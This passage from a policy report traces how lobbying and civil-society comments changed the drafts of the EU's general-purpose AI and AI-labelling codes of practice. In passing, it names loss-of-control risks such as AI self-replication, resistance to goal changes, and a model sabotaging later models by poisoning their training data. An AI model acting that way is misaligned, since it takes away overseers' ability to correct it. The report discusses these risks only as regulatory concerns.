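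| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Named, with election interference as an example | Named, but defined by harm to people's decisions | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named separately | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, if illegal | Optional | Not named, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

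Loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee or correct an autonomous model, stayed on the list throughout. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the risk's original name, which stakeholders had found clearer, and expanded its description to include self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The drafters' note does not identify these stakeholders, who may have included AI safety groups. The risk was already in the first draft, so comments on the drafts can't explain why it was included. Groups could have asked for it in the consultation before the first draft, or the experts could have chosen it themselves.

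Whether a risk was named mattered more under the third draft. The second draft had required companies to define severity levels, including an unacceptable one, for every systemic risk they identified. The third draft required this only for the four named risks and left it optional for others, such as discrimination. One of its examples of an unacceptable level was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data.

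### How discrimination left the list

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which has seen the papers, Google and Microsoft both sent lobby papers to member states arguing, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk. The companies probably coordinated, or copied from a common source such as a trade association. The third draft then moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. A provider had to assess these risks only if it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

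The companies therefore got what they wanted, but the drafters gave other reasons for the change. They said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They considered some of the dropped risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the products built on models. This is a respectable legal argument, and the drafters may have believed it regardless of what Google and Microsoft wrote. But the definition was the same in December, when they still named discrimination.

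CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, went through the laws that were supposed to fill the gap:

- The AI Act's rules on systems apply to a product built on a model only if the product itself falls into a regulated category. The company that builds the product often can't correct a bias in the underlying model.
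- Regulators had not settled how the GDPR applies to AI models.
- The relevant duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms, contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models handled African American English better but produced output more prejudiced against its speakers. The research shows that greater scale can worsen some kinds of discrimination, but not that discrimination is specific to the most capable models. CDT's argument about the gaps in other laws is stronger.

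### The joint letter and the partial return of rights

Later in March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, asked her to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images back on the list of systemic risks. The signatories included rights groups such as ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights, but also The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on the governance of advanced AI.

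The drafters also argued that companies could comply more easily if the code followed safety frameworks many of them already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content. They also warned that external assessors would examine only the risks that providers had selected, so leaving a risk off the list would weaken the other safeguards too.

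Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act sent Virkkunen a similar letter, which the press reported on 25 March. They wrote that the drafters had read the definition of systemic risk more narrowly than it required.

The final text partly reversed the earlier changes. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, explains that signatories must first list potential risks from broad types that include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. Under the third draft, a company could more easily have skipped these subjects. But the company still decides which of the potential risks are systemic, and discrimination did not return to the code's list of named risks.

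Civil society groups judged the result differently. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights group that took part, welcomed the code's more comprehensive approach to systemic risk but thought the Commission had still put industry's interests first. EPD considered the code's reference to democratic processes too vague to protect elections.

The rights groups probably influenced this change, since industry was pushing the other way and nothing in the third draft suggested that the experts planned to reverse themselves. The lawmakers deserve credit too, and they could speak with more authority about what the Act meant. Both groups also wrote to a politician, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as participation in the drafting. The last round is harder to trace than the earlier ones because the final text has no notes on who asked for what.

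### External evaluation became stricter

Companies usually test their own models. External evaluation brings in independent experts, who have less reason to overlook a problem. The second draft required external evaluation before release only if a provider couldn't show that its model posed no more risk than models already on sale, or if the provider lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. A provider that tried in good faith to find an assessor and failed could rely on its own tests.

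The drafters recorded a clear disagreement over this clause. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors, that the assessments might be unnecessary, and that the rule could become a system of official approval before release. Other stakeholders strongly supported mandatory testing.

The third draft reversed the default by requiring independent assessors, from November 2025, to examine every systemic risk a provider had identified, unless the model was similar to or derived from one already shown to be safe. A provider that found no qualified assessor would have to treat the missing assessment as an additional source of risk. After release, providers would also have to give outside researchers free access for safety research, including to versions without some of the usual safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against researchers who followed the rules.

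Providers won several concessions. They got the grace period until November, could turn away assessors who wouldn't protect trade secrets, and no longer had to offer "non-restrictive" access to released models. The draft also made clear that the AI Office would not necessarily take part in assessments before release.

Civil society groups disagreed about whether the clause had improved. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT welcomed it, and the institute said the change made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. WITNESS recalls complaining in March of a retreat from external evaluation by default. The final text kept that default, with exceptions for similar models and for providers that search for an evaluator without success. WITNESS still wanted a more robust requirement. The wording supports the view that the clause improved, although its effect depends heavily on how generously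 companies interpret "similar".

### Whistleblower protection became shorter

An EU directive of 2019 already protects employees who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. The code's second draft restated the directive's main duties because various stakeholders had asked for this. Companies with more than 50 employees would set up confidential reporting channels, respond within three months and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The draft also suggested ways to measure compliance, such as anonymous hotlines and yearly staff training.

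The third draft replaced all this with a single commitment. Companies would not retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and would tell staff once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports. Some stakeholders had feared that paraphrasing the directive would create legal confusion. Several small companies and civil society organisations had wanted to keep a reference to it, so the drafters moved the reference to the explanatory text.

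The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the protections had been "seemingly stripped back". They had become broader in one respect, because the new promise also bound companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the directive does not cover. It also protected workers who reported a systemic risk, even if no one had broken a law. Larger companies still had to follow the directive, so their employees lost less than a comparison of the drafts suggests.

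The final text no longer includes the promise not to retaliate as a separate commitment. It lists not retaliating among the examples of a healthy risk culture, which companies agree to promote. This is weaker because the examples are not necessarily duties themselves.

### Copyright divided civil society

Copyright was the most heavily lobbied part of the code. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resisted the copyright measures far more strongly than it resisted external evaluation.

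NGOs and authors wanted different things. The European Writers' Council wanted to know which works companies had used, so that authors could complain or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. COMMUNIA, which defends users' rights and the public domain, also wanted transparency but worried that strict rules on output would lead companies to block lawful uses. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) traces the main measures through all four versions of the code.

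| Subject | First two drafts | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Second draft: check that the supplier complied with copyright law | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt | Deleted |
| Opt-outs in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what to avoid | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Second draft: best efforts to comply | Best efforts to comply | Comply, if the method is a recognised standard or widely accepted |
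| Output that infringes copyright | First draft: measures covering products built on the model; second draft: best efforts to prevent models from reproducing works | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Appropriate technical safeguards |
| Public information about copyright compliance | Second draft: publish it | Publishing a summary is only encouraged | The same |

Companies and NGOs agreed on one important change. The first draft contained measures to stop products built on a model from infringing copyright. Model providers objected, and so did civil society organisations, including COMMUNIA, because the measures would in effect have required filters on what the products could produce. Such filters can't easily distinguish a parody or quotation from a copy. The drafters deleted the measures from the second draft, but they might have done so even if only the companies had objected.

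COMMUNIA has a better claim to have influenced the rules on opt-outs. The chair of the copyright group had insisted throughout that the code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, the one existing international standard, and "best efforts" for everything else. COMMUNIA and rightsholders argued that robots.txt does not work well for music and films on other people's platforms, and that the code should cover future standards. The final text dropped "best efforts" and required compliance with other recognised methods, which made the code stricter for companies than the chair had said it could be. Rightsholders probably contributed at least as much to this change as COMMUNIA did, since they are an industry with its own money and lawyers.

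The model providers did better on datasets and publication. Google and Microsoft had argued that the second draft would reverse the burden of proof by making them demonstrate compliance. The third draft weakened the check on datasets, and the final text removed it. However, COMMUNIA reports that the chair attributed the removal to criticism from every category of stakeholder, so the companies' objections may not be the only cause. Nobody gives a similar explanation for the loss of public disclosure, which COMMUNIA called a missed opportunity.

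The third draft kept the ban on infringing uses of a model, except for open-source models, whose licences can't contain one. Corporate Europe Observatory exaggerates one of the losses when it reports that this ban became a promise of "reasonable efforts". That phrase replaced "best efforts" in the second draft's commitment to stop models from reproducing works they had trained on.

### Whether safety requests fared better than rights requests

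Loss of control stayed on the code's list of risks in every version, while discrimination became optional and returned only within a broad category. The rules on external evaluation, a priority for many safety groups, became stricter.

Some safety requests also failed. The third draft dropped a fixed six-month cycle for reassessing models and a regular check on whether companies were following their own safety frameworks. Providers had complained that these assessments created too much paperwork. The second draft had required companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports on each model, with redactions. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risks. However, companies would keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, because stakeholders had found the shorter period inadequate.

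The two sets of requests also overlap. Rights groups wanted external evaluation too, and safety-minded organisations signed the letter on fundamental rights.

The drafters' expertise may explain part of the difference. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI, chaired the group on technical mitigation. Experts like him didn't need an NGO to tell them about that risk. But the same 13 people had named discrimination in their first two drafts, so their expertise doesn't explain why they later removed it.

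The Act's wording can't explain the removal of discrimination by itself either, because it didn't change between drafts. But it did make discrimination easier to remove. Once companies and governments pressed for a shorter code, the drafters could justify dropping discrimination because weaker models also pose that risk, an argument they would have struggled to make about loss of control.

The burden on companies fits the timing better. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised internationally. Several had written safety frameworks covering cyberattacks and biological weapons, so including these risks in the code required little new from them. Most of the frameworks did not cover discrimination. Companies therefore had more to gain by fighting over the risks to rights, and the drafters wanted a code that companies would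 sign.

External evaluation is the exception. The drafters tightened this requirement even though it was expensive and intrusive and providers objected to it. The experts' own convictions, supported by NGOs, may have outweighed industry's resistance. The expense was also modest for companies of this size. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that testing, monitoring and transparency cost only a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power to train such models.

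### Whether the code exceeded the Act

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google and Microsoft told member states that the code went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

The drafters accepted part of this criticism. In the third draft they removed a duty to document how many users a model had, saying the Act did not require it. They also said they had narrowed the publication duties to match the Act more closely. Providers had made the same point about publication after the first draft.

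Rights groups thought the code demanded less than the Act, because it made it optional to consider risks that the Act mentions. Companies that thought the code excessive could also be right, since the two criticisms concern different clauses. But the lawmakers' letter supported the rights groups on the meaning of systemic risk, and the companies were free to comply with the Act in another way.

Nemitz and Oueslati are generally sceptical of such complaints. They recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, but now processes them routinely. Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, so neither is neutral. They also report that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the code in June 2025, when other participants could no longer see how the text was changing.

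### Leaving the talks

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Reporters Without Borders withdrew before the code was finished. It had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models produce. The code does not name any of these as a separate risk, although it mentions manipulation and threats to democratic processes, which overlap with them. No source connects any change in the text to the group's withdrawal.

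Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that continued participation let the drafters "rubber stamp" the code, but feared that the minimum requirements would fall if civil society left. The US privacy groups had faced a similar choice over facial recognition, but leaving risked less in the EU because the AI Act would apply whatever happened to the code. Leaving also gave NGOs little leverage, because they had no votes and the code didn't need their signatures.

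The companies' signatures mattered much more. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let the companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative said the drafters aimed to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Timber companies had a similar advantage at the FSC.

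### Who signed, and what followed

The Commission and the AI Board approved the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign the code, and the concessions in later drafts did not change its decision. EPD concludes that large companies can opt out without consequence and that the EU needs binding rules. But EPD overlooks the AI Act, which binds Meta even though it did not sign, and which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have two more years to comply than newer ones.

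The third draft recommended reviewing the code every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies. WITNESS wants civil society to take part in these updates and wants the Commission to update the three chapters separately.

Companies are already discussing with the Commission what some of the clauses mean. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the third meeting of a taskforce of signatories, which considered how to forecast dangerous capabilities and identify harmful manipulation. NGOs have seats on the equivalent body for the disinformation code because they signed that code. Only model providers can sign the AI code, so NGOs have no such right to a seat when the taskforce discusses how to apply it to the risks they argued over.

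## The EU code on labelling AI-generated content

The EU's second code under the AI Act covers how to tell people which images, videos, recordings and texts AI has made or altered. Six independent experts began writing it in November 2025, four months after the code for general-purpose AI appeared. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. As with the earlier code, companies, civil society groups and academics commented on drafts, and the experts decided which comments to adopt.

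### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act puts separate duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible.

Deployers must tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Art, satire and fiction need only a notice that does not spoil the work.

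These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a company signs the code. According to the European Commission, authorities in different countries each make their own assessment of a company that complies by other means. Signing is therefore easier for a company that operates across the EU.

### Who could take part

The opening consultation drew 187 written submissions, fewer than half the 427 that preceded the earlier AI code. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess led a working group on marking and detection, and Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan led one on labelling. They published the first draft on 17 December 2025 and the second on 5 March 2026. Participants had just over five weeks, including Christmas, to comment on the first draft and 25 days for the second.

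Civil society had more equal access than in the earlier process, at least formally. The Commission says it invited all participants and observers to the plenaries, working groups and workshops. *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes AI providers, industry associations and civil society attending the same sessions. The Commission also published the minutes and a list of participants. For the earlier code, model providers had their own workshops, and a writers' organisation could not get a full list of participants. Companies may still have had private contacts. The experts acknowledged also receiving feedback outside the formal channels, but did not say from whom.

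Changes to this code are harder to trace than changes to the earlier one, because the second draft has only a general introduction, without the notes on individual changes that accompanied the earlier code's drafts. The human rights group WITNESS took part in both working groups and published its comments on both drafts. The evidence on companies comes mainly from meeting summaries. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage amid disputes* reports that industry raised concerns about compliance burdens and technical feasibility, while civil society groups and researchers wanted stronger safeguards. Consumer, disability and media groups may have had different priorities from WITNESS.

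The table follows three matters through the texts.

| Matter | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated or AI-assisted | Deployers "will use" the two categories | Removed | Only a basic AI label required |
| Common icon | Deployers "will apply" it | Optional | Optional |
| Free detection tools | For users and "other interested parties" | Also for researchers, civil society and media, by name | The same groups named |

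### Fully AI-generated or AI-assisted

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed two categories that every deployer would use. "Fully AI-generated" covered content produced by the system without any authentic human material. "AI-assisted" covered mixed content in which AI had affected something important, such as the meaning or emotional tone. Examples included replacing a face and summarising a human text. Removing background noise could also count if it made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else.

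The experts deleted these categories from the second draft. WITNESS had criticised the categories but had not asked for their deletion. In its January comments, WITNESS (2026) asked for less subjective terms, warned against dividing content into "made by AI" and "made by human", and objected to the idea that all AI-generated content is meant to deceive. The first draft had referred to "different degrees of deceitful content", and the second no longer uses such language. WITNESS deserves some credit for that change, although deleting the categories would have removed most of the language anyway.

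In April, WITNESS (2026) called the new draft "the worst of both worlds". Labels could still read "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI", but the code no longer explained the difference, so two platforms might label the same video differently. WITNESS urged the experts to choose between a neutral icon that leads to more information and categories with shared definitions. WITNESS somewhat overstated the problem, because the draft made these phrases optional and a deployer could display just the letters "AI". But providers still had to record in a file's metadata whether AI had generated or manipulated the content, and the draft gave them no shared test for telling the two apart.

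The deletion suited anyone who thought the code too prescriptive. The technology trade association CCIA Europe held a roundtable six days before the first draft appeared (*In Pictures*, 2026). Participants warned about excessive burdens and "labelling fatigue", but they included officials, academics and civil society as well as companies.

The experts also had a legal reason for removing the categories, since Article 50 refers to content that is "artificially generated or manipulated" and does not mention AI-assisted content. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, they said that elements going beyond the Act had become voluntary. This does not fully explain the removal, because they could have kept the categories as a voluntary measure. No source shows who persuaded them to remove the categories altogether.

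### The common icon becomes optional

Under the first draft, deployers would apply a common icon and support the development of an interactive EU version that people could click to see what AI had generated or changed. The second draft let deployers choose their own icon or label, as long as it clearly displayed the letters "AI" and people could see it when they first encountered the content. A taskforce would work on the interactive version later.

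WITNESS wanted a single, simple, interactive icon, similar to an information symbol. In April it asked the experts to preserve the interactive element and make any interim labels compatible with each other. The EU has since created a set of common icons, but they are optional, as the Commission says only that deployers "may use" them. In its July assessment of the final code, WITNESS (2026) said that signatories need only apply a bare "made by AI" flag and are merely encouraged to give a fuller account of where content came from.

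The experts gave practical reasons for the change. They thought interactive labels had promising effects on trust, but not all deployers would have access to the technology, and the experts had little time before the final text was due. CADE reports that smaller companies also worried about systems that large platforms could afford more easily. These are good reasons to delay an interactive icon, but weaker reasons not to require a static one, which deployers could download for free. Some deployers, however, already had their own labels.

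The final text is closer to industry's general wish for flexibility than to WITNESS's request, but no source names a company that asked for an optional icon. Google's position is ambiguous. When the company signed the code, Massin (2026) warned in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that "overlapping AI labels" could confuse people, a problem that a compulsory icon might have reduced by replacing competing designs.

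### Free access to detection tools

Invisible marks are useful only if someone can check for them. The first draft required providers to offer a free interface or public detector for content from their own systems. The second draft named independent researchers, civil society and media organisations among those who could use it. Another clause required providers to evaluate how easily fact-checkers, journalists and NGOs could get access. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the final code again names researchers, civil society and media organisations, and WITNESS confirms that the tools are free.

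The second draft changed who could use the tools from "interested" parties to "legitimate" ones, which might let a provider refuse someone access. This probably matters little in practice, because the second draft also gave access to anyone exposed to the content.

In January, WITNESS supported free detection and argued that security concerns did not justify restricting it. The final text provides free access, but so did the first draft, so comments on the drafts can't be the reason it was included. WITNESS or others may have asked for it in the autumn consultation. The experts could also have derived it from Article 50, which requires AI output to be detectable. The list of named groups appeared after the first round of comments, but WITNESS's January submission did not ask for such a list, and it is not known who wrote it.

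The largest companies also had less reason to resist. Google already had a watermarking technology, SynthID, and says it has been working with OpenAI, Apple and others to spread its use. Requirements that matched existing company practice also tended to survive in the earlier AI code.

The free tools look only for marks that a provider has added, which seriously limits them. WITNESS pointed out that people had stripped the watermarks from videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, within days of its release. Forensic detectors look for traces that a model leaves in the content, so they can work when the marks are missing. The first draft required providers to develop such detectors if other companies could build AI systems on their models. The second draft made this optional, so journalists kept free access to tools for marked content but were no longer promised help with unmarked content.

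### Was the second draft less burdensome?

The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the March text as more flexible and less burdensome to comply with. The table compares this description with some of the other clauses.

| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Several layers, including metadata and a hidden watermark | At least two layers, plus a public watermark on audio, images and video | Stricter |
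| Record of AI and human edits | Required where technically possible | Encouraged | Looser |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Marks built in during training | No separate duty | Looser |
| Logs or digital fingerprints of output | Required where other marks are inadequate | Optional | Looser |
| Privacy of people who check content | No specific rule | Providers may not keep exact copies or identify the person | Stricter |
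| Reports of missing labels | Deployers provide a confidential channel | Encouraged | Looser |
| Text exempt from labelling because an editor is responsible | Record the editor and the date of review | No date needed, but publish the editor's contact details | Mixed |

The Commission's description is accurate for most of these clauses, especially those for deployers. But providers would also have new duties to add the public watermark and to help create a shared directory of watermarks and a common detection interface. The experts made the code lighter mainly by removing or weakening additional safeguards, and they spelled out the central duties of marking and detection in more detail.

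The limits of the Act weakened WITNESS's case on open-weight models. Article 50 applies to AI systems, and WITNESS conceded in January that the underlying models were out of scope. It still argued that compliance required marking during training, because once a company releases the weights, anyone can use them to produce unmarked content. In April it suggested sharing the work among the developers who release a model, those who modify it and the platforms that host it. The final code only encourages marking for open-weight models.

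WITNESS had more success on privacy. It had asked the experts to keep personal information out of marks by default, and the second draft added privacy safeguards for watermarks and logs, but no equivalent wording for metadata, which WITNESS considered the most important layer. The GDPR's privacy rules already applied, so the experts may have added the safeguards without WITNESS's prompting.

WITNESS did not win its largest demand, which was for providers to keep a record of which AI tools had changed a piece of content and in what order, with personal details protected. Protecting those details would answer the objection that such records expose the people behind a video. The second draft made the whole record optional, and it remained so in the final code. WITNESS also failed to get strong requirements for public reporting, which would have let outsiders check whether signatories keep their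 promises.

More equal access to meetings thus did not prevent the code from being loosened in a similar way to the earlier one. It may have prevented a greater loosening, but no industry draft exists to show what the experts would otherwise have written. Member states and members of the European Parliament also contributed to the second draft, and the Commission wanted simpler rules. Any of them could have had more effect than the companies.

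### Who signed

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's official list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers, including some that signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed only the providers' section. Amazon, Apple, Adobe and xAI were not on the list.

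Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose AI, while Amazon signed all of it and xAI signed one chapter. Companies therefore seem to judge each code separately. Dropping the duty to mark open-weight models may have made the labelling code easier to accept for companies that release such models, including Meta and Mistral AI, but no source links their signatures to this change.

News publishers such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania signed as deployers. The media had interests on both sides of the code, because journalists benefit from free detection tools but their employers have to label some of what they publish. A few associations and foundations also signed, so non-profits that use AI themselves can join.

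The Commission planned to launch two taskforces of signatories in September 2026 to share practices and advise on how to apply the code. Under the March draft, civil society was to join discussions about marking technology, and other stakeholders were to help develop the icon. In its announcement, the Commission mentions only signatories, so the role of groups such as WITNESS is unclear. The Commission has promised to revise the code at least every two years, and WITNESS intends to ask again for compulsory records of AI edits when that happens.

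## How far the texts moved, and what moved them

In most of the eight cases, civil society groups got at least one clause they wanted, but they rarely got the one they wanted most. The last column of the table rates how strong the evidence is that these groups caused the changes, regardless of how large the changes were.

| Case | Drafter | Civil society's role | Could it block? | Legal backstop | Outside pressure | What moved its way | Evidence |
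|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR codes | Trade associations | Commented, if consulted | No | GDPR applies anyway | Little recorded | Some telemarketing rules, such as proof of consent | Weak |
| EU disinformation code | Companies in 2018; companies and NGOs in 2022 | Adviser, then signatory | No | Vague threat in 2018; Digital Services Act by 2022 | Election scandals, criticism from the Commission | Fact-checking, reporting by country | Moderate for fact-checking, otherwise weak |
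| US facial recognition code | All participants, then mainly trade associations | Negotiator until the walkout | Unclear | Laws in two states | Lawsuits in Illinois | Almost nothing | Strong on the refusal of consent, weak on the effect of leaving |
| NETmundial and UN review | Mixed committees; two diplomats | Speaker and commenter | No | None | Snowden revelations | Open governance, a permanent forum | Strong for some losses, weak for gains |
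| ICANN | Community working group, then the Board | Working group member | Not alone | None | US deadline for new accountability rules | Human rights commitment | Fairly strong |
| Palm oil (RSPO) and forests (FSC) | Member groups and staff | Voting member | RSPO: only on the Board; FSC: yes | None for the 2014 and 2018 rules | Buyers' policies, Greenpeace campaigns | Forest protections, communities' consent | Moderate |
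| General-purpose AI code | Independent experts | Commenter | No | AI Act | Letters from NGOs and lawmakers | External evaluation, partial return of rights risks | Moderate until the last round |
| AI labelling code | Independent experts | Commenter | No | AI Act | Little recorded | Less accusing language, some privacy rules | Weak |

The gain at ICANN is the best documented because minutes and emails show the Board resisting a commitment that advocates then obtained. At NETmundial, it is easier to identify who weakened the text than who improved it.

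### Votes

The FSC is the case that fits least well with the idea that votes decided the outcome. Environmental members alone could block any change there, so civil society should have done best at the FSC. They did win a rule on intact forests, but in 2025 most of the environmental vote went to replacing it. Their veto could not stop companies from leaving. In the general-purpose AI code, the rule on external evaluation became stricter even though civil society groups had no vote.

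At the RSPO, NGOs had votes for years before members banned deforestation, so votes alone can't explain the ban. Their seats on the Board may explain why the requirement to get communities' consent returned to the 2024 standard. A veto seems more useful for saving an existing clause than for adding a new one, and it seems to work only while companies want to remain members.

### Legal backstops

Companies refused several requests about the disinformation code in 2018 and accepted versions of them in 2022, after the Commission had proposed a binding law. Palm oil fits this pattern least well, because growers accepted a costly ban on deforestation without pressure from any comparable law.

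A legal backstop also does little to explain which of civil society's demands succeed. The AI Act backed the whole general-purpose AI code, yet in the same draft the drafters tightened external evaluation and removed discrimination from the list of named risks. The GDPR backs its codes too, but they show hardly any sign of NGO influence. The law may have made companies willing to accept a stricter text overall, while the drafters still chose which parts to make strict.

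### Outside pressure

Pressure from buyers is the best explanation for the palm oil ban. Pressure explains NETmundial least well, because the text on surveillance ended up close to what the US wanted despite the anger over the Snowden revelations. The US risked little by refusing a clause in a non-binding statement, whereas a palm oil grower that refused the ban risked losing customers.

Public campaigns may also fail to reach the people whose support matters. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns and US agency rules, finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress. Public interest coalitions run most of the campaigns, but legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. The general-purpose AI code was an exception. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act sided with the rights groups, and risks to fundamental rights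 partly returned to the text.

### Allies among companies and governments

Overlap between civil society's aims and another party's interests fits more cases than any other explanation. NETmundial's support for open internet governance suited the US government. Model providers and digital rights groups both opposed rules that would have led to copyright filters. Google already had a watermarking system when the labelling code required free detection tools. Research on US agencies also suggests that allies help. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

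The general-purpose AI code fits this explanation worst. Providers objected to mandatory external evaluation, and no company or government is on record as the source of the stricter rule. Firms that sell evaluations might have wanted it, however. This possibility points to a weakness in the explanation, because when hundreds of organisations take part, a researcher can nearly always find one that shared an NGO's aim. It is then hard to tell whether the NGO needed the ally or whether the ally would have won alone.

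None of the four explanations is enough by itself. The larger gains usually came when civil society had an ally that the companies or the board could not easily ignore. That ally was the buyers for palm oil, the US government at ICANN, and the Commission for the 2022 disinformation code.

### Principles last longer than costly duties

Civil society seems to win principles and procedures more often than burdensome duties. The 2018 disinformation code is a small example. The companies accepted requests to protect free expression and anonymous accounts, but refused to disclose how political adverts were targeted.

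Demanding duties are sometimes adopted too, but they often weaken once companies have to comply. Platforms dropped most of the fact-checking measures they had signed up to. The RSPO replaced its definition of protected forest with one that is probably looser. The FSC's rule on intact forests began to weaken after it became a specific limit on logging. The external evaluation rule for AI models is too recent to compare. By contrast, the UN's Internet Governance Forum became permanent, and ICANN's human rights clause is still in its bylaws, perhaps because neither has required much of anyone.

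US agencies also accept minor requests more readily. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that comments asking only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while comments asking for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. Counting accepted comments can therefore make participation look more effective than it was.

### Whether gains disappear at the last closed stage

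NETmundial's final committee diluted clauses on surveillance and on ICANN's structure when the public could no longer comment. The other cases follow this pattern less consistently. The last, unpublished round of drafting on the general-purpose AI code removed a check on datasets, but it also restored attention to fundamental rights and strengthened copyright opt-outs. In the UN review, the surveillance safeguards disappeared more than a month before governments adopted the text, and civil society had time to object. The RSPO's consent requirement came back late in the process.

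Evidence from the United States gives more support to the suspicion that late stages favour business. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, statistically analysed more than 1,500 regulations sent to the White House's Office of Management and Budget for review. Lobbying was associated with changes during review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A change at this stage need not weaken a rule, though, and agencies may expect trouble with rules that attract lobbyists.

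Some of the largest losses came after adoption. The FSC's Board issued guidance that allowed much lower levels of forest protection, and an ICANN subgroup interpreted the human rights clause narrowly. Platforms revised their lists of commitments while the disinformation code barely changed. An NGO that leaves when members adopt a text may miss the decisions that determine what the text requires.

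Groups can also influence a text before its first draft. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Susan Webb Yackee argues that interest groups often have important influence on US rules before agencies publish a proposal, by getting subjects into it and keeping others out.

### Studies of US agency rules

US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final version. The two AI codes were drafted in a similar way, with a few people making the decisions after many outsiders commented.

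In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

Resources may be part of the reason. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials.

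Newer research finds a weaker link between comments and changes. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They used a language model to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they addressed, and checked samples by hand. They compared 12,243 proposed obligations with the final rules.

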